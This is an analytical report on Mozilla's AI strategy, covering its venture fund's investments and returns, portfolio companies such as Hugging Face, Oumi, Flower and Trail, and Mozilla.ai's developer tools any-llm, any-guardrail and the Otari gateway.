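The four model builders mostly avoid competing on size. Lelapa AI makes language models for African languages that need relatively little computing power. The fund describes Adaption as a bet against "brute-force AI". In May 2026 Adaption launched a product that automates fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. Nous Research develops open-source models, and Answer.AI is a research laboratory that does its work in public. Avoiding competition on size is sensible for companies backed by Mozilla's small cheques, since the fund could not pay for even a small part of a leading model's training.

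Mozilla's January report names five of the ten investments made in 2025: Oumi, Koodos, Roseman, Jozu and Union. Musubi, which uses AI to moderate online content, is presumably a sixth. According to the Mozilla Ventures blog, Musubi raised $5 million from three investors, including Mozilla, in February 2025, and Jozu raised $4 million in May for software that businesses use to package and run AI models.

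For 2026, Mozilla promised to expand its investments. Mozilla Ventures' *Investing in founders that push the internet*, the fund's home page, shows three new companies as of mid-November:

- Adaption, announced in February.
- Galtea, announced in March, which tests whether AI agents work reliably. The fund came across its work while visiting the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.
- Era, announced in April, which is building a software platform for AI gadgets.

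The fund also put more money into Fiddler in January. In February it explained why it had backed Union, which Mozilla had already counted under 2025. Three new companies in ten and a half months looks like a slower pace than ten in a year, but venture funds often announce investments months late or not at all.

### How large the cheques are

Mozilla Ventures does not publish a typical investment size, but dividing its initial $35 million by 55 companies gives an average of about $636,000. NFX's *Mozilla Ventures*, an entry in an investor directory, gives a range of $100,000 to $5 million and a "sweet spot" of $1.5 million. The sweet spot cannot be the average, because 55 cheques of that size would total $82.5 million, more than twice what the fund started with. Some of the companies were also raising very little. EU-Startups' *Munich-based trail secures €1.45 million pre-seed for its AI governance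 copilot* (2024) puts Trail's entire first round at about $1.6 million, barely more than NFX's sweet spot for a single cheque.

The true average for a first cheque is probably below $636,000. Venture funds commonly charge about 2% a year for running costs, which would come to $7 million over ten years. They also hold money back for follow-on investments, which are purchases of more shares when a company they have backed raises its next round. If Mozilla's fund paid ordinary fees and kept a third of the remainder for follow-ons, it would have about $18.7 million for first cheques, or $340,000 per company. The figure would be lower still if some of that money has not yet been invested, but higher if Mozilla pays the fund's running costs from another budget.

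Investments also vary widely in size around the average. The fund has worked with Betaworks, a New York investor, on accelerators, which are short programmes that usually put small sums into a batch of very young companies. A few such batches would quickly raise the number of companies without using much of the money.

In Mozilla's accounts, the group's stakes in young companies and venture funds were worth $23.9 million at the end of 2024. The fund then held a little over 45 companies, so the average holding was worth about $530,000. At that price, the ten companies added in 2025 and the three added in 2026 would have cost nearly $7 million, bringing the total to about $31 million before fees and follow-on investments. This is only an estimate, because book value can differ from the price paid, but it suggests that the fund has used most of its original $35 million. If so, any real expansion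 would need new money, from Mozilla's reserves or from outside.

### Results after four years

The fund has no publicly known exits, meaning sales of its holdings, which usually happen when another company buys the startup. PipeSeed's *Mozilla Ventures*, another directory entry, lists none, but it tracks only 14 of the companies and could easily have missed a small sale. Mozilla's January account of the fund mentions neither exits nor closures. It is normal for a fund that invests this early to have no exits after four years, but some of its 55 young companies have probably closed quietly, since it would be extraordinary for none to have failed. At least one has changed course. Block Party began as a harassment filter, but by late 2024 it was offering to correct people's privacy settings across their online accounts.

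Later rounds are a better early sign, because they show that other investors were willing to put more money into a company. The clearest case is Fiddler, which raised $30 million in January 2026 in a Series C, typically a company's fourth or fifth round. Mozilla Ventures took part as an existing shareholder. Union raised $38.1 million in February, according to Mass Investor Database's *Mozilla Ventures*, but Mozilla may have first invested in that round, which would make it weaker evidence of Mozilla's judgement. Two large rounds are too few to rate a portfolio of this size, particularly as funds publicise their successes.

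The evidence that the fund serves Mozilla's mission consists mainly of products. In August 2026 the fund reported that Pindo had built a voice assistant for a Rwandan bank, the country's first in Kinyarwanda. Pindo's founder is a former Mozilla fellow who worked on Common Voice, so the fund has kept a useful person connected to Mozilla. According to Nanabhay, Germ Network made the first consumer app to use a new internet standard for encrypted messaging, which Mozilla had helped to write. Both are achievements, though neither the fund nor Nanabhay mentions how many people use the products.

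The fund has also published a report on lessons from 50 founders of 30 of its portfolio companies, based on their meeting in Barcelona in November 2025. Mozilla's *How founders are meeting the moment* summarises the report's 16 essays. The founders argue that openness can protect a business from competitors if the company plans for it from the start, because a community that maintains and trusts shared software is hard to copy. They also warn that such communities take years to build. Lelapa AI contributed a different idea of openness, based on its licence for African-language data, which draws on Māori principles of data sovereignty and is meant to ensure that the communities who supplied the data share in its value.

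Most usefully, founders described customers' fear as their main competitor, because a manager who buys from the largest cloud company will not be blamed if something goes wrong. To overcome that fear, a small company has to offer features such as single sign-on (one login for all of a firm's software), controls on what each employee can do, and a record of every action. These features are dull and expensive to build, and half a million dollars from Mozilla pays for a few engineers for a year. The summary describes such obstacles frankly, but it gives no figures for revenue, survival or later investment. It also draws on the founders who came to Barcelona, who were unlikely to include those whose companies had failed.

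### The search for outside money

In January 2026 Surman told CNBC that the fund was interested in raising more capital. Accounts of the interview differ on how firm that interest was. Slashdot described the fund as "exploring" the idea, while Storyboard18 described it as "seeking" the money. Mozilla had already invited other investors to get in touch at the fund's launch in 2022.

Mozilla Ventures appears not to have raised the money yet. In mid-November 2026 there was no announcement of a second fund or an outside investor on its home page. It may still be in private talks, since American securities rules discourage many funds from advertising while they raise money. The $5 million described in *Mozilla Data Collective Raises $5M to Scale a More Equitable Data Ecosystem* went to the Data Collective, not the venture fund.

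Outside capital would come with conditions. Mozilla is the only investor in its fund, so it can accept a poor return if the mission benefits. Pension funds usually can't accept that trade, so Mozilla would do better to approach foundations and wealthy individuals. Ex/ante, a fund that backs privacy and security tools, raised its first $33 million from such sources, including the Ford Foundation and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm*. Mozilla's $35 million is therefore an ordinary size for a fund with a social mission.

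Among specialist AI funds it is small. DIG Ventures, a London firm that invests in software infrastructure for AI, closed its third fund in October 2026, as reported by Dina (2026), in *MuleSoft founder’s DIG Ventures closes $120M fund for AI infrastructure*. The two funds invest at similar stages but in very different ways:

| | Mozilla Ventures | DIG Ventures, third fund |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $35 million | $120 million |
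| Companies | More than 55 | About 30 planned |
| Fund size per company | About $0.6 million | About $4 million |
| Role in investment rounds | Led 3 of the 14 that PipeSeed tracks | Plans to lead most |
| Source of the money | Mozilla | Institutions and technology founders |

DIG has more than six times as much money per company as Mozilla Ventures, so it can lead rounds, which normally means negotiating the price and terms and often taking a board seat. It can also afford to keep funding the companies that do well. DIG says that 80% of the companies in its previous fund raised more institutional money within two years. Mozilla could publish the same measure for its own fund.

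Mozilla's approach makes a large financial return less likely. Investors in a seed round together often buy about a fifth of a company. If Mozilla supplied $500,000 of a $4 million round on those terms, it would own 2.5%. If the company then sold a fifth of itself to new investors in each of two more rounds, Mozilla's share would fall to 1.6% unless it bought more. For that stake alone to earn back the fund's $35 million, the company would have to sell for about $2.2 billion. Seed funds usually depend on one or two such successes, but Mozilla has improved its chances of having one by investing in many companies.

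### What keeps a company to its mission

Mozilla says it uses screening and side letters to apply its double bottom line to companies it does not own. Screening probably influences which founders receive money, but there is much less reason to think that either method can hold a company to its mission if the company later comes under pressure to drop it.

Mozilla's own organisations have a nonprofit parent that can replace their directors. A shareholder with 1.6% of a startup cannot appoint a director, block a sale or stop the company from closing its code unless a contract gives it that right. Mozilla is poorly placed to demand such a right when founders have made room for it in a funding round. Entrepreneur quoted Surman as saying of the first three companies that "they all opened up space on their cap table for Mozilla". (A cap table lists who owns how much of a company.)

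A side letter partly solves this problem, because a contract binds the company however few shares the other party holds. If a startup promised in writing to keep its code open, Mozilla could in principle enforce the promise with a 1% stake. A general promise to respect the Manifesto would be much harder to enforce, since Mozilla would have to prove a breach and persuade a court to order a remedy. Later investors may also insist that a company cancel its older side agreements before they invest, and a fund that sued founders it had backed would struggle to attract new ones. Mozilla credits the letters with shaping its approach to the whole portfolio, but its strategy contains no example of a letter changing what a company did.

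Screening has a different weakness because it happens only once. A founder may sincerely share Mozilla's values at the pre-seed stage and then raise ten or fifty times as much from investors who do not. Mozilla's founders warned in Barcelona that "misaligned capital can quietly erode your mission". In Fiddler's latest round, Mozilla was one of at least ten named investors, including several far larger funds and the venture arms of big corporations. Nothing suggests that Fiddler has changed its aims, but if its other investors wanted it to, Mozilla could not outvote them.

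Commitments that a company cannot take back are more dependable. Once a company releases code under an open licence, anyone can keep using and improving that version, whatever the company does next. Flyte, the open-source software that Union built its business on, is now a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts software shared by many companies. A new owner of Union could keep its future products closed, but could not withdraw Flyte. Mozilla could make steps like these a condition of investing. It would be most likely to get them in a very small first round, where $500,000 might be a third of the money and the founders have few other offers.

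## Four AI companies Mozilla has backed

Mozilla Ventures' varied AI holdings include Hugging Face, Oumi, Flower and Trail. Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing open models. Oumi makes software for customising them, Flower trains models on data that has to stay with its owner, and Trail automates the paperwork that AI rules require. None of the four sells a large model that competes with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Hugging Face and Oumi help customers do without a closed provider for some tasks, while Flower and Trail work mostly in markets that OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve.

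All four would probably have found funding without Mozilla. If its money made a noticeable difference to any of them, it was Trail, by far the smallest. Mozilla's own stakes are not public, but the rounds give some idea of their size:

| Company | Round Mozilla joined | Size of round | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably Series D, August 2023 | $235 million | Salesforce Ventures |
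| Flower | Series A, February 2024, or earlier | $20 million | Felicis |
| Trail | Pre-seed, July 2024 | €1.45 million | CapitalT |
| Oumi | Seed, January 2025, or soon after | $10 million | Venrock and Obvious Ventures |

### Hugging Face: where developers find open models

Developers can upload the weights of their trained models to Hugging Face, usually with a page explaining what the model does and the terms of use. Anyone can search the site, try many of the models in a web browser and download one with a few lines of code. People often fine-tune a model for their own tasks and upload the result, so one release from a large laboratory can lead to thousands of variants. According to Nvidia, the chipmaker that is now buying Hugging Face, more than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models and 500,000 data sets.

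Most of this is free. Hugging Face earns its money mainly from cloud services (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*). It sells companies private versions of the site and runs models for them on rented computers. The hosting service is its closest equivalent to OpenAI's main product for developers, because customers of both send text to someone else's machines and pay for the answers. But Hugging Face customers choose the model and can later move it to another host or to their own machines, which OpenAI's customers cannot do with a closed model.

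Hugging Face's revenue is small for a site of this importance. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision*, puts it at roughly $150 million a year. More than 200,000 companies use the site, so the average is at most $750 per company, and most presumably pay nothing.

Hugging Face therefore competes with OpenAI and Anthropic only for work that a smaller open model can do well enough. That could be a large share of the market. Roman Stanek, who runs the software company GoodData.AI, told Deutscher's publication he believed small, specialised models would eventually power 80% of AI applications. In other ways Hugging Face is more like a marketplace than a rival. OpenAI has published open-weight models there, and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, is an investor in the company.

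Mozilla is also an investor in Hugging Face, which its 2025 strategy gives as an example of the fund's open-source holdings. Mozilla is not among the 40 backers listed in AlleyWatch's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face in $12.93B Deal* (2026), and its stake is probably tiny. The stake probably dates from August 2023, because Hugging Face had raised its earlier money before Mozilla's fund existed, although the fund could also have bought older shares from another investor. The August 2023 round raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2023), which advised Nvidia on its part in the round. Salesforce Ventures announced in *Welcome, Hugging Face!* (2023) that it was leading the round.

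At the 2023 price, a cheque of $500,000 would have bought about 0.01% of Hugging Face.

### What the sale to Nvidia means for Mozilla

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Shareholders are to receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion is for retaining employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). A stake that cost $500,000 in 2023 would bring in about $1.3 million if no new shares had diluted it. That is a good return for under four years, but it is small compared with a $35 million fund. To earn back the fund from this sale alone, Mozilla would have needed to invest about $13 million in 2023.

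If Mozilla had invested in Hugging Face early and now held 1.6%, roughly what a typical seed investment might leave it with after later rounds, it would be due about $190 million. The fund's general approach of buying small stakes very early could therefore be very profitable, but it seems to have bought its small stake in Hugging Face late.

The sale would be the fund's first publicly known exit, if it still holds the shares and the deal goes through. As of early December 2026, regulators had not cleared the purchase, which the companies expect to complete in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post on 12 November and returned to it on 1 December, but Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the sale was still planned despite the upheaval.

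The deal is more troubling for Mozilla's mission. Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. But Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) leaves open whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. It could do so without technically breaking the promise, for example by giving its own chips better documentation or cheaper computing time. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Deutscher that Nvidia would also learn which models and data sets were catching on weeks before the technology press did.

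The Register, a British technology site, wants regulators to block the purchase, according to a Chinese report by 虎嗅网, *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026). It compared the deal to a carmaker buying the main fuel distributor and the main school for mechanics. Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year earlier, according to the same report. Delangue explained the change of mind by saying that open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed more resources.

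Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site healthy, because people who download models need chips to run them. But it also sells chips to the makers of closed models, and its finance chief said in August that it had invested nearly $50 billion in laboratories developing advanced AI. Nvidia profits whether open or closed models do better, so it has no particular reason to help open models displace closed ones.

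Mozilla could do nothing about this as a shareholder. Far larger investors, including Google and Amazon, also held shares, and Hugging Face had raised $395.2 million in all, so it did not need Mozilla's money. If Nvidia started to favour its own products, developers could copy most of the models to another site, since open licences usually allow that, but it would be much harder to persuade 18 million people to look for them there.

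### Oumi: software for building custom models

For a company with a particular job in mind, downloading a model is only the start. Oumi, a young firm in Seattle, makes open-source software for the work that follows. Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts incoming letters by type and urgency:

1. The insurer picks an open model and collects old letters along with the correct labels. If it has too few, it can use another model to write artificial ones.
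2. It fine-tunes the model on these examples.
3. It tests the result on letters that were not in the training set, and compares it with the original model and with alternatives.
4. It installs the finished model on its own computers or on rented ones.

Programmers can do all this with separate free tools, but making them work together takes time. Oumi puts the stages on one platform and records the data, code and settings so that others can repeat the work. According to NeuronFeed's *AI's Linux moment*, an entry in a startup directory, the platform can train models with 10 million to 405 billion parameters, from scratch or by fine-tuning.

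It would replace the fine-tuning that a closed provider sells, and the use of the customised model. With Oumi, the insurer keeps the model's weights. OpenAI's customers have been able to upload examples and get a version of a closed model trained on them, but they cannot download that version and may lose it when OpenAI retires the underlying model.

Many insurers may not train their own model, because a strong closed model can often sort letters correctly from written instructions alone, which take an afternoon to prepare. Training a small model makes most sense when an insurer handles enough letters for the cost of processing each one to matter, or when the letters must stay on its premises. Oumi competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers with these needs, but hardly at all for others. Its software can also send requests to closed models, for instance to compare them with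 a custom one, so some of its users still pay the closed providers.

Oumi takes openness more seriously than Mozilla usually does. In its launch announcement, Oumi promised "open code, open data, open weights", which is close to the strict definition of open source, and complained about companies that pass off open-weight models as open source. But its customers don't have to meet that standard. The platform supports models of up to 405 billion parameters, the size of a well-known open-weight model from Meta, which has never released the training data. A custom model built on that one would not be open source by Oumi's standard.

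Oumi's founders have the right experience. Manos Koukoumidis worked on generative AI at Google, and Oussama Elachqar was a machine-learning engineer at Apple. Elachqar told GeekWire that they were building "the world's biggest AI research lab", meaning a network that included 15 universities in the United States and Britain. Like Mozilla's fund manager, the company is a public benefit corporation. According to NeuronFeed, Oumi's software has more than 9,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark projects they like. The stars show real interest among developers, but starring a project is free, and Oumi's revenue is not public. The company hopes to make money by building custom models for businesses.

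Oumi announced its $10 million seed round in January 2025 and named four investors, none of them Mozilla. Mozilla counts Oumi among its 2025 investments and mentioned it in its strategy that June, so Mozilla must have either joined the seed round without being named or bought shares within a few months of it. If investors received a fifth of the company for the $10 million, as they often do in seed rounds, $500,000 at the same price would have bought 1%.

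Oumi could clearly raise money without Mozilla. Obvious Ventures, one of the lead investors, gave the same reasons for investing as Mozilla. Shah (2025) wrote in the firm's *Why We Invested in Oumi* that a handful of companies closely guarded their models and methods, and that this concentration of power was a problem for businesses and researchers. Mozilla can be encouraged that other investors find the argument convincing, but it also means that Mozilla was not filling a gap in the market when it backed Oumi.

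### Flower: training on data that stays where it is

Oumi's software works best when one organisation has all the data it needs. Often the data is split among several organisations, and the law or caution stops them from pooling it. Flower Labs makes open-source software for federated training, which sends the model to each organisation's data instead.

Suppose three hospitals want to train a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care, but may not share their records. They work in rounds:

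1. A coordinator sends every hospital a copy of the current model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records, which slightly changes the parameters.
3. Each hospital sends the changes, known as an update, back to the coordinator. The records stay in the hospital.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the average to the model and begins the next round.

Hospitals with more records count for more in the average. For each parameter *w*, the coordinator calculates:

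new *w* = old *w* + (n₁/n) × Δ₁ + (n₂/n) × Δ₂ + (n₃/n) × Δ₃

Here Δ₁ is the change the first hospital sent, n₁ is the number of records it trained on, and n is the total number of records in all three hospitals. Say the hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and a parameter is now 0.500. Training raises it by 0.100 at the first hospital, lowers it by 0.020 at the second and raises it by 0.040 at the third. The weighted average is 0.010 − 0.006 + 0.024 = 0.028, so the new value is 0.528. The coordinator does this for every parameter, and there may be billions of them. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the method in 2016 and called it federated averaging.

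Flower's software distributes the model, starts the training at each site, collects the updates and averages them. The hospitals supply the data and decide what to train. StartupOG, another startup directory, lists Samsung, Bosch, two financial technology companies and Mozilla itself as users, so Mozilla is apparently a customer as well as a shareholder.

Flower would replace a closed provider's fine-tuning service, which requires customers to upload their examples. Many organisations accept this if a contract promises confidentiality. Those that refuse have few alternatives among closed models, because federated training puts a full copy of the weights on every participant's computers, and a company that keeps its weights secret will not want to share them with participants. Of the four companies' products, Flower's gives open models the clearest technical advantage.

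In its strategy, Mozilla argued that the enormous computing needs of today's AI favour big companies. It proposed to "aggressively explore" federated training with Flower to spread those needs more widely. It also planned a discussion paper on Mozilla as a "trusted data hub" and experiments with Flower and others in which people would share their data with developers on agreed terms.

### The limits of federated training

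Communication is the most obvious obstacle. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a hospital would need about 19 minutes to send an update of that size and another 19 minutes to receive the new model. Machines in a data centre normally exchange updates after every training step, and a long training run may have 100,000 steps. Exchanging updates that often over the hospital's connection would take about seven years, not counting the training itself.

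If each hospital instead trained for 500 steps between exchanges, they would take only five days. But the copies drift apart in the meantime. A children's hospital and a cancer centre will change the model in different ways, and the average of the two may not work well for either.

Privacy is also weaker than it seems, because an update carries traces of the records used to compute it. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images and sentences from updates alone. They started with random data and adjusted it until it produced the same update as the real data. Their attack works best on updates from a few examples, and is much harder when an update combines hundreds of steps on thousands of records.

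Hospitals can also encrypt their updates so that the coordinator learns only the total. This protects each hospital from the coordinator, but it doesn't stop the finished model from memorising a patient's details. Adding random noise to the updates reduces both risks but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Keeping records at each hospital is a useful safeguard, but hospitals would still need encryption and noise for strong privacy.

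The communication problem has proved easier to solve for language models than many people expected. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on eight separate groups of machines with 500 times less communication than usual, and it performed as well as one trained normally. Flower has worked on the same problem with a laboratory at the University of Cambridge. Their first result, which Mozilla Ventures reported in early 2024, was a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Later that year Lorenzo Sani and colleagues, including Flower's co-founder Nicholas Lane, described Photon, a system that trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with 64 to 512 times less communication than standard methods. The models predicted text slightly better than ones trained in a single place.

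In April 2025 Flower was also a partner in Collective-1, billed as the first "decentralized and user owned" language model. According to *Wired*, it had 7 billion parameters, and its training data included private messages from X, Reddit and Telegram.

The Google DeepMind and Photon experiments showed that distant computers can work together to train language models of moderate size. But the researchers mainly used public text, which anyone could have gathered in one place, so the results mostly address a different problem from the hospitals'. The experiments did not show that adding private records would make a model better, which is the main commercial argument for Flower.

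Photon's models were also small. By mid-2025, some open-weight models had reached a trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many as Photon's largest. In ordinary federated training, every participant needs machines that can hold and train the whole model. Very few hospitals could do that with a trillion-parameter model, whose weights alone take up about two terabytes. Federated training also divides the computing among more owners without reducing the total, so it helps Mozilla's cause only if those owners have spare machines. Big companies can use the same techniques to link their own data centres, and Google invented several of them.

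For now Flower mainly serves organisations that have valuable data but cannot pool it, a market that OpenAI and Anthropic leave alone. Detweiler and Pezeshki predicted in *Why Federated AI Will Be Everywhere, Soon* that this market would grow as laws such as the EU's AI Act made moving sensitive data riskier, particularly across borders. They had an obvious interest in saying so because their firm, Felicis, had just invested $15 million in Flower.

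That was three-quarters of the $20 million Series A that Flower Labs (2024) announced in February 2024. Mozilla Ventures may have contributed to the remaining $5 million. Flower named it among its investors but didn't specify when each had joined. At the $100 million valuation that Kahn (2024) reported in *Fortune*, $500,000 would have bought Mozilla half a percent of the company. Flower could easily have replaced a contribution of that size. Its other backers included the startup accelerator Y Combinator and Hugging Face's Delangue, who invested privately.

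Mozilla may have been more useful to Flower as a customer than as an investor, because a company that sells privacy gains more from a well-known browser maker using its software than from another half a million dollars.

### Trail: paperwork for AI rules

Trail, based in Munich, sells to companies that must show their AI systems are safe and legal. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires technical documentation for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending. A bank that builds a system to assess loan applications needs its developers to explain how the system works and its lawyers to explain what the documents must contain.

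Trail's software gathers and analyses information about an AI project and organises it so that both groups can use it, according to Startbase's company profile, *trail*. It then automates much of the documentation and the approval process, according to Tech.eu's *trail secures €1.45M pre-seed funding to enable trustworthy AI systems* (2024). At the bank, the record of the system's training data and test results would build up as the developers worked, so nobody would have to reconstruct it before an audit. Munich Startup's *Weekly wrap up 19 2025* (2025) repeats a figure of up to 80% less time spent on compliance, which is a best case and presumably comes from Trail.

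Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers a product quite like Trail's, so Trail has little to replace. Like the other governance companies in Mozilla's portfolio, it supplies users of closed models as well as other customers. One of those companies, Credo AI, has moved even closer to the big providers. According to Mozilla Ventures, Credo AI connected its product in May 2025 to Azure AI Foundry, the Microsoft service through which many businesses use OpenAI's models.

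Trail may also help open models. A closed provider can give its customers much of the paperwork about a model, whereas a company that downloads one from Hugging Face often has to assemble it alone. By making compliance easier, Trail would remove one reason to choose the closed model. The effect is probably small, since users of closed models can buy the same software.

Tech.eu's *trail*, an entry in a funding database, listed only one funding round for Trail as of 4 November 2026: €1.45 million in July 2024. A team of ten could spend that much on salaries in about two years, and more than two have passed. If Trail is still operating at that size, it must rely largely on revenue from customers or have raised more money without announcing it. Either would be respectable for a company that started with so little, but Trail has not grown as fast as venture funds usually hope.

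Mozilla's money probably mattered more here than at the other three companies. CapitalT led the round, joined by Mozilla Ventures, NP-Hard Ventures, Common Magic and several private investors. If the four funds had supplied the whole round in equal parts, Mozilla's share would have been about €360,000. Without that quarter of their first round, the three founders, who were fresh from university, might have hired fewer people or spent some months finding a replacement. They would probably have found one, since a lead investor had already committed.

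## Mozilla.ai, the Data Collective and the grant programmes

Unlike the startups in Mozilla's venture fund, Mozilla.ai and the Mozilla Data Collective exist only because Mozilla paid to start them. It committed $30 million to Mozilla.ai and up to $10 million to the Collective. Both have working products, but there is little public evidence that either can support itself. The Foundation's grants to outsiders are much smaller and fell by about two-thirds in 2024.

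### Mozilla.ai's changes of direction

Mozilla founded Mozilla.ai in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, with broad initial plans. *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023) described a startup and a community that would begin with tools to make generative AI safer and more transparent, and with recommendation systems that did not misinform people. Moez Draief, a former academic and industry chief scientist, was managing director. The first board included Surman, Karim Lakhani of Harvard, and Navrina Singh of Credo AI, a Mozilla Ventures portfolio company.

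By August 2025 the company had four main products, all for software developers and none of them a recommendation system. It had a new chief executive, John Dickerson, who had co-founded a company that monitors AI systems. He told the technology site SiliconANGLE that Mozilla.ai had started as "more of a pure R&D lab" and that his job was to turn it into a business with revenue and outside investors. According to the site's article, *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025), he planned to release a first commercial product that October and raise a Series A round in early 2026. The product would contain Mozilla.ai's open-source components but would not itself be open source.

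Mozilla.ai does not appear to have announced a Series A since then, and it may have lost Dickerson, who was to raise it. In early December 2026 Mozilla listed a chief of staff and a vice-president of engineering as the company's leaders, but no chief executive. It also listed no one from Mozilla.ai on the group's executive council, which is supposed to include the head of every Mozilla organisation. Dickerson was still promoting the company's products on its blog in July, so he presumably left in the second half of the year. The lack of a chief executive is awkward because Mozilla's strategy treats the company as the focal point of its work for developers.

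The founding money may also be running low. At $200,000 per person per year, $30 million would pay a team of 40 from March 2023 until about the end of 2026. Unless Mozilla.ai has had a smaller team, it will soon depend on customers, new investors or more of Mozilla's reserves.

### any-llm: one way to call many models

A program usually reaches a language model through an API, a fixed set of commands for requesting work from another computer. Providers' APIs do much the same things but differ in their details, such as the form in which an answer comes back. A developer who has written a program for one provider may therefore have to change code in many places to move to another. Mozilla.ai released any-llm, a free library for the Python programming language, in July 2025 to hide those differences. This example, adapted from the library's documentation, sends one question to three companies:

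```python
from any_llm import completion

question = [{"role": "user", "content": "What is Python?"}]

completion(provider="openai", model="gpt-4o-mini", messages=question)
completion(provider="anthropic", model="claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", messages=question)
completion(provider="mistral", model="mistral-small-latest", messages=question)
```

Only the provider and model names change. The first two models are closed, while Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of many of its models.

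The library passes each request to the provider's official software and converts the answer into the format that OpenAI uses, as Mozilla.ai explained in *Introducing any-llm*. The rest of the program therefore works the same way whichever company supplied the answer. LiteLLM, an older free library, does a similar job, but its developers rewrite each provider's interface, which in Mozilla.ai's view leads to compatibility problems. Services such as OpenRouter send the traffic through an intermediary's server, which any-llm doesn't need because it runs inside the developer's program. It can also call models on the developer's machine, so a team could build a prototype on a closed model and later move it to an open one running in its office.

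With any-llm, changing the provider takes one line of code, but for a serious application that is probably the smaller part of the work of switching. Checking that the program still works takes longer. Developers often refine their written instructions for months to suit a particular model, and the same instructions may get worse answers from another. If an insurer uses a program to sort incoming letters, for example, a new model might rate urgency differently or add a sentence of explanation where the program needs a single word. The insurer would have to rerun its tests and probably rewrite some instructions.

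Developers have taken a moderate interest in the library. It had about 2,200 stars on GitHub and 68 contributors in May 2026, according to beam's *mozilla-ai/any-llm*, an entry in a directory that tracks AI software. Oumi's software has about four times as many stars.

### any-guardrail: the same idea for safety filters

Companies that offer a chatbot to the public often add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks the main model's input or output and flags abusive or dangerous text. Many guardrails are AI models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Mozilla.ai points out in *One interface for keeping AI agents safe* that each has its own prompts and categories of harm, so a developer who wants to compare several has to write separate code for each.

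With any-guardrail, the developer names a filter and submits a text. The library converts the text to the form that the filter expects and returns the result in a common format. A bank could run the same thousand customer messages through five filters and choose one by comparing how many attacks each catches and how many harmless messages it blocks. Some of the filters are small, fast classifiers, while others are full language models, which are slower but can apply the bank's own written policy.

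In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai reported research from 2026 in which language models judged other models' answers, with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run and GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2, so the same safety check was much more thorough with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In one case, a judge with tools found a factual error that the judge without them had missed, and lowered its verdict from a pass to borderline.

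Even with a common interface, the filters still differ in what they classify as harmful. If the bank replaces one filter with another and keeps the same threshold, it may block far more or far fewer messages. The bank has to test the new filter on its own messages first, though the library makes that test easier.

### Otari: a gateway for a whole organisation

any-llm and any-guardrail are components that a programmer adds to a single program. Otari, which Mozilla.ai now presents as its leading product, applies the same approach to everything an organisation does with AI. It is a gateway, meaning a server through which all of a company's requests to AI models pass.

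Dickerson (2026) made the case for it in *The Control Layer*. Most companies now use dozens of models, he wrote, and have little idea what they are getting for the money. A feature that costs $200 a month in testing can cost $20,000 a month once customers use it. Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses also need a record of which model gave which answer, to whom and why. Many companies track all this with spreadsheets and improvised code.

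A company that uses Otari gives every employee, team or AI agent its own key with a spending limit. When an agent sends a request, Otari checks the key and the remaining budget, applies any guardrails and forwards the request to the chosen model. If the provider is down, Otari can try another. It also logs each request's cost, errors and length in tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. A manager might learn from the log that one team's agent has spent half the month's budget on summaries that a much cheaper model could write.

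Otari lets any model a customer selects search the web, retrieve web pages and run code. This may be its most useful feature for open models, though it is less prominent than others. Closed providers include such tools in their own services, but a downloaded model comes without them, and setting them up is part of the inconvenience that Mozilla says drives developers to closed systems.

Otari also reverses Mozilla.ai's earlier position on gateways. When the company released any-llm, it advertised the lack of a gateway as an advantage, because gateways add complexity and make customers dependent on another company. That objection applies less to Otari, since anyone can run it for free on their own servers. The change also has a commercial reason, because few developers will pay for a small library that runs inside their own program, but a company may well pay someone to host and maintain a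 gateway.

Mozilla.ai charges little for Otari. Customers of the hosted version pay the providers' list prices plus a 4.5% fee whenever they add money to their account, according to *Otari by Mozilla AI*, the product's home page. Those who bring their own accounts with the providers pay no fee. A customer who adds $100 pays a fee of $4.50, and card processing would typically take about $3 of that. Mozilla wants at least three of its organisations to earn more than $25 million a year. To earn that much from top-up fees alone, Otari would need customers to buy about $556 million of model use through it every year. Subscriptions and paid support for large companies are more promising, but Mozilla.ai does not appear to have published its revenue or its number of customers.

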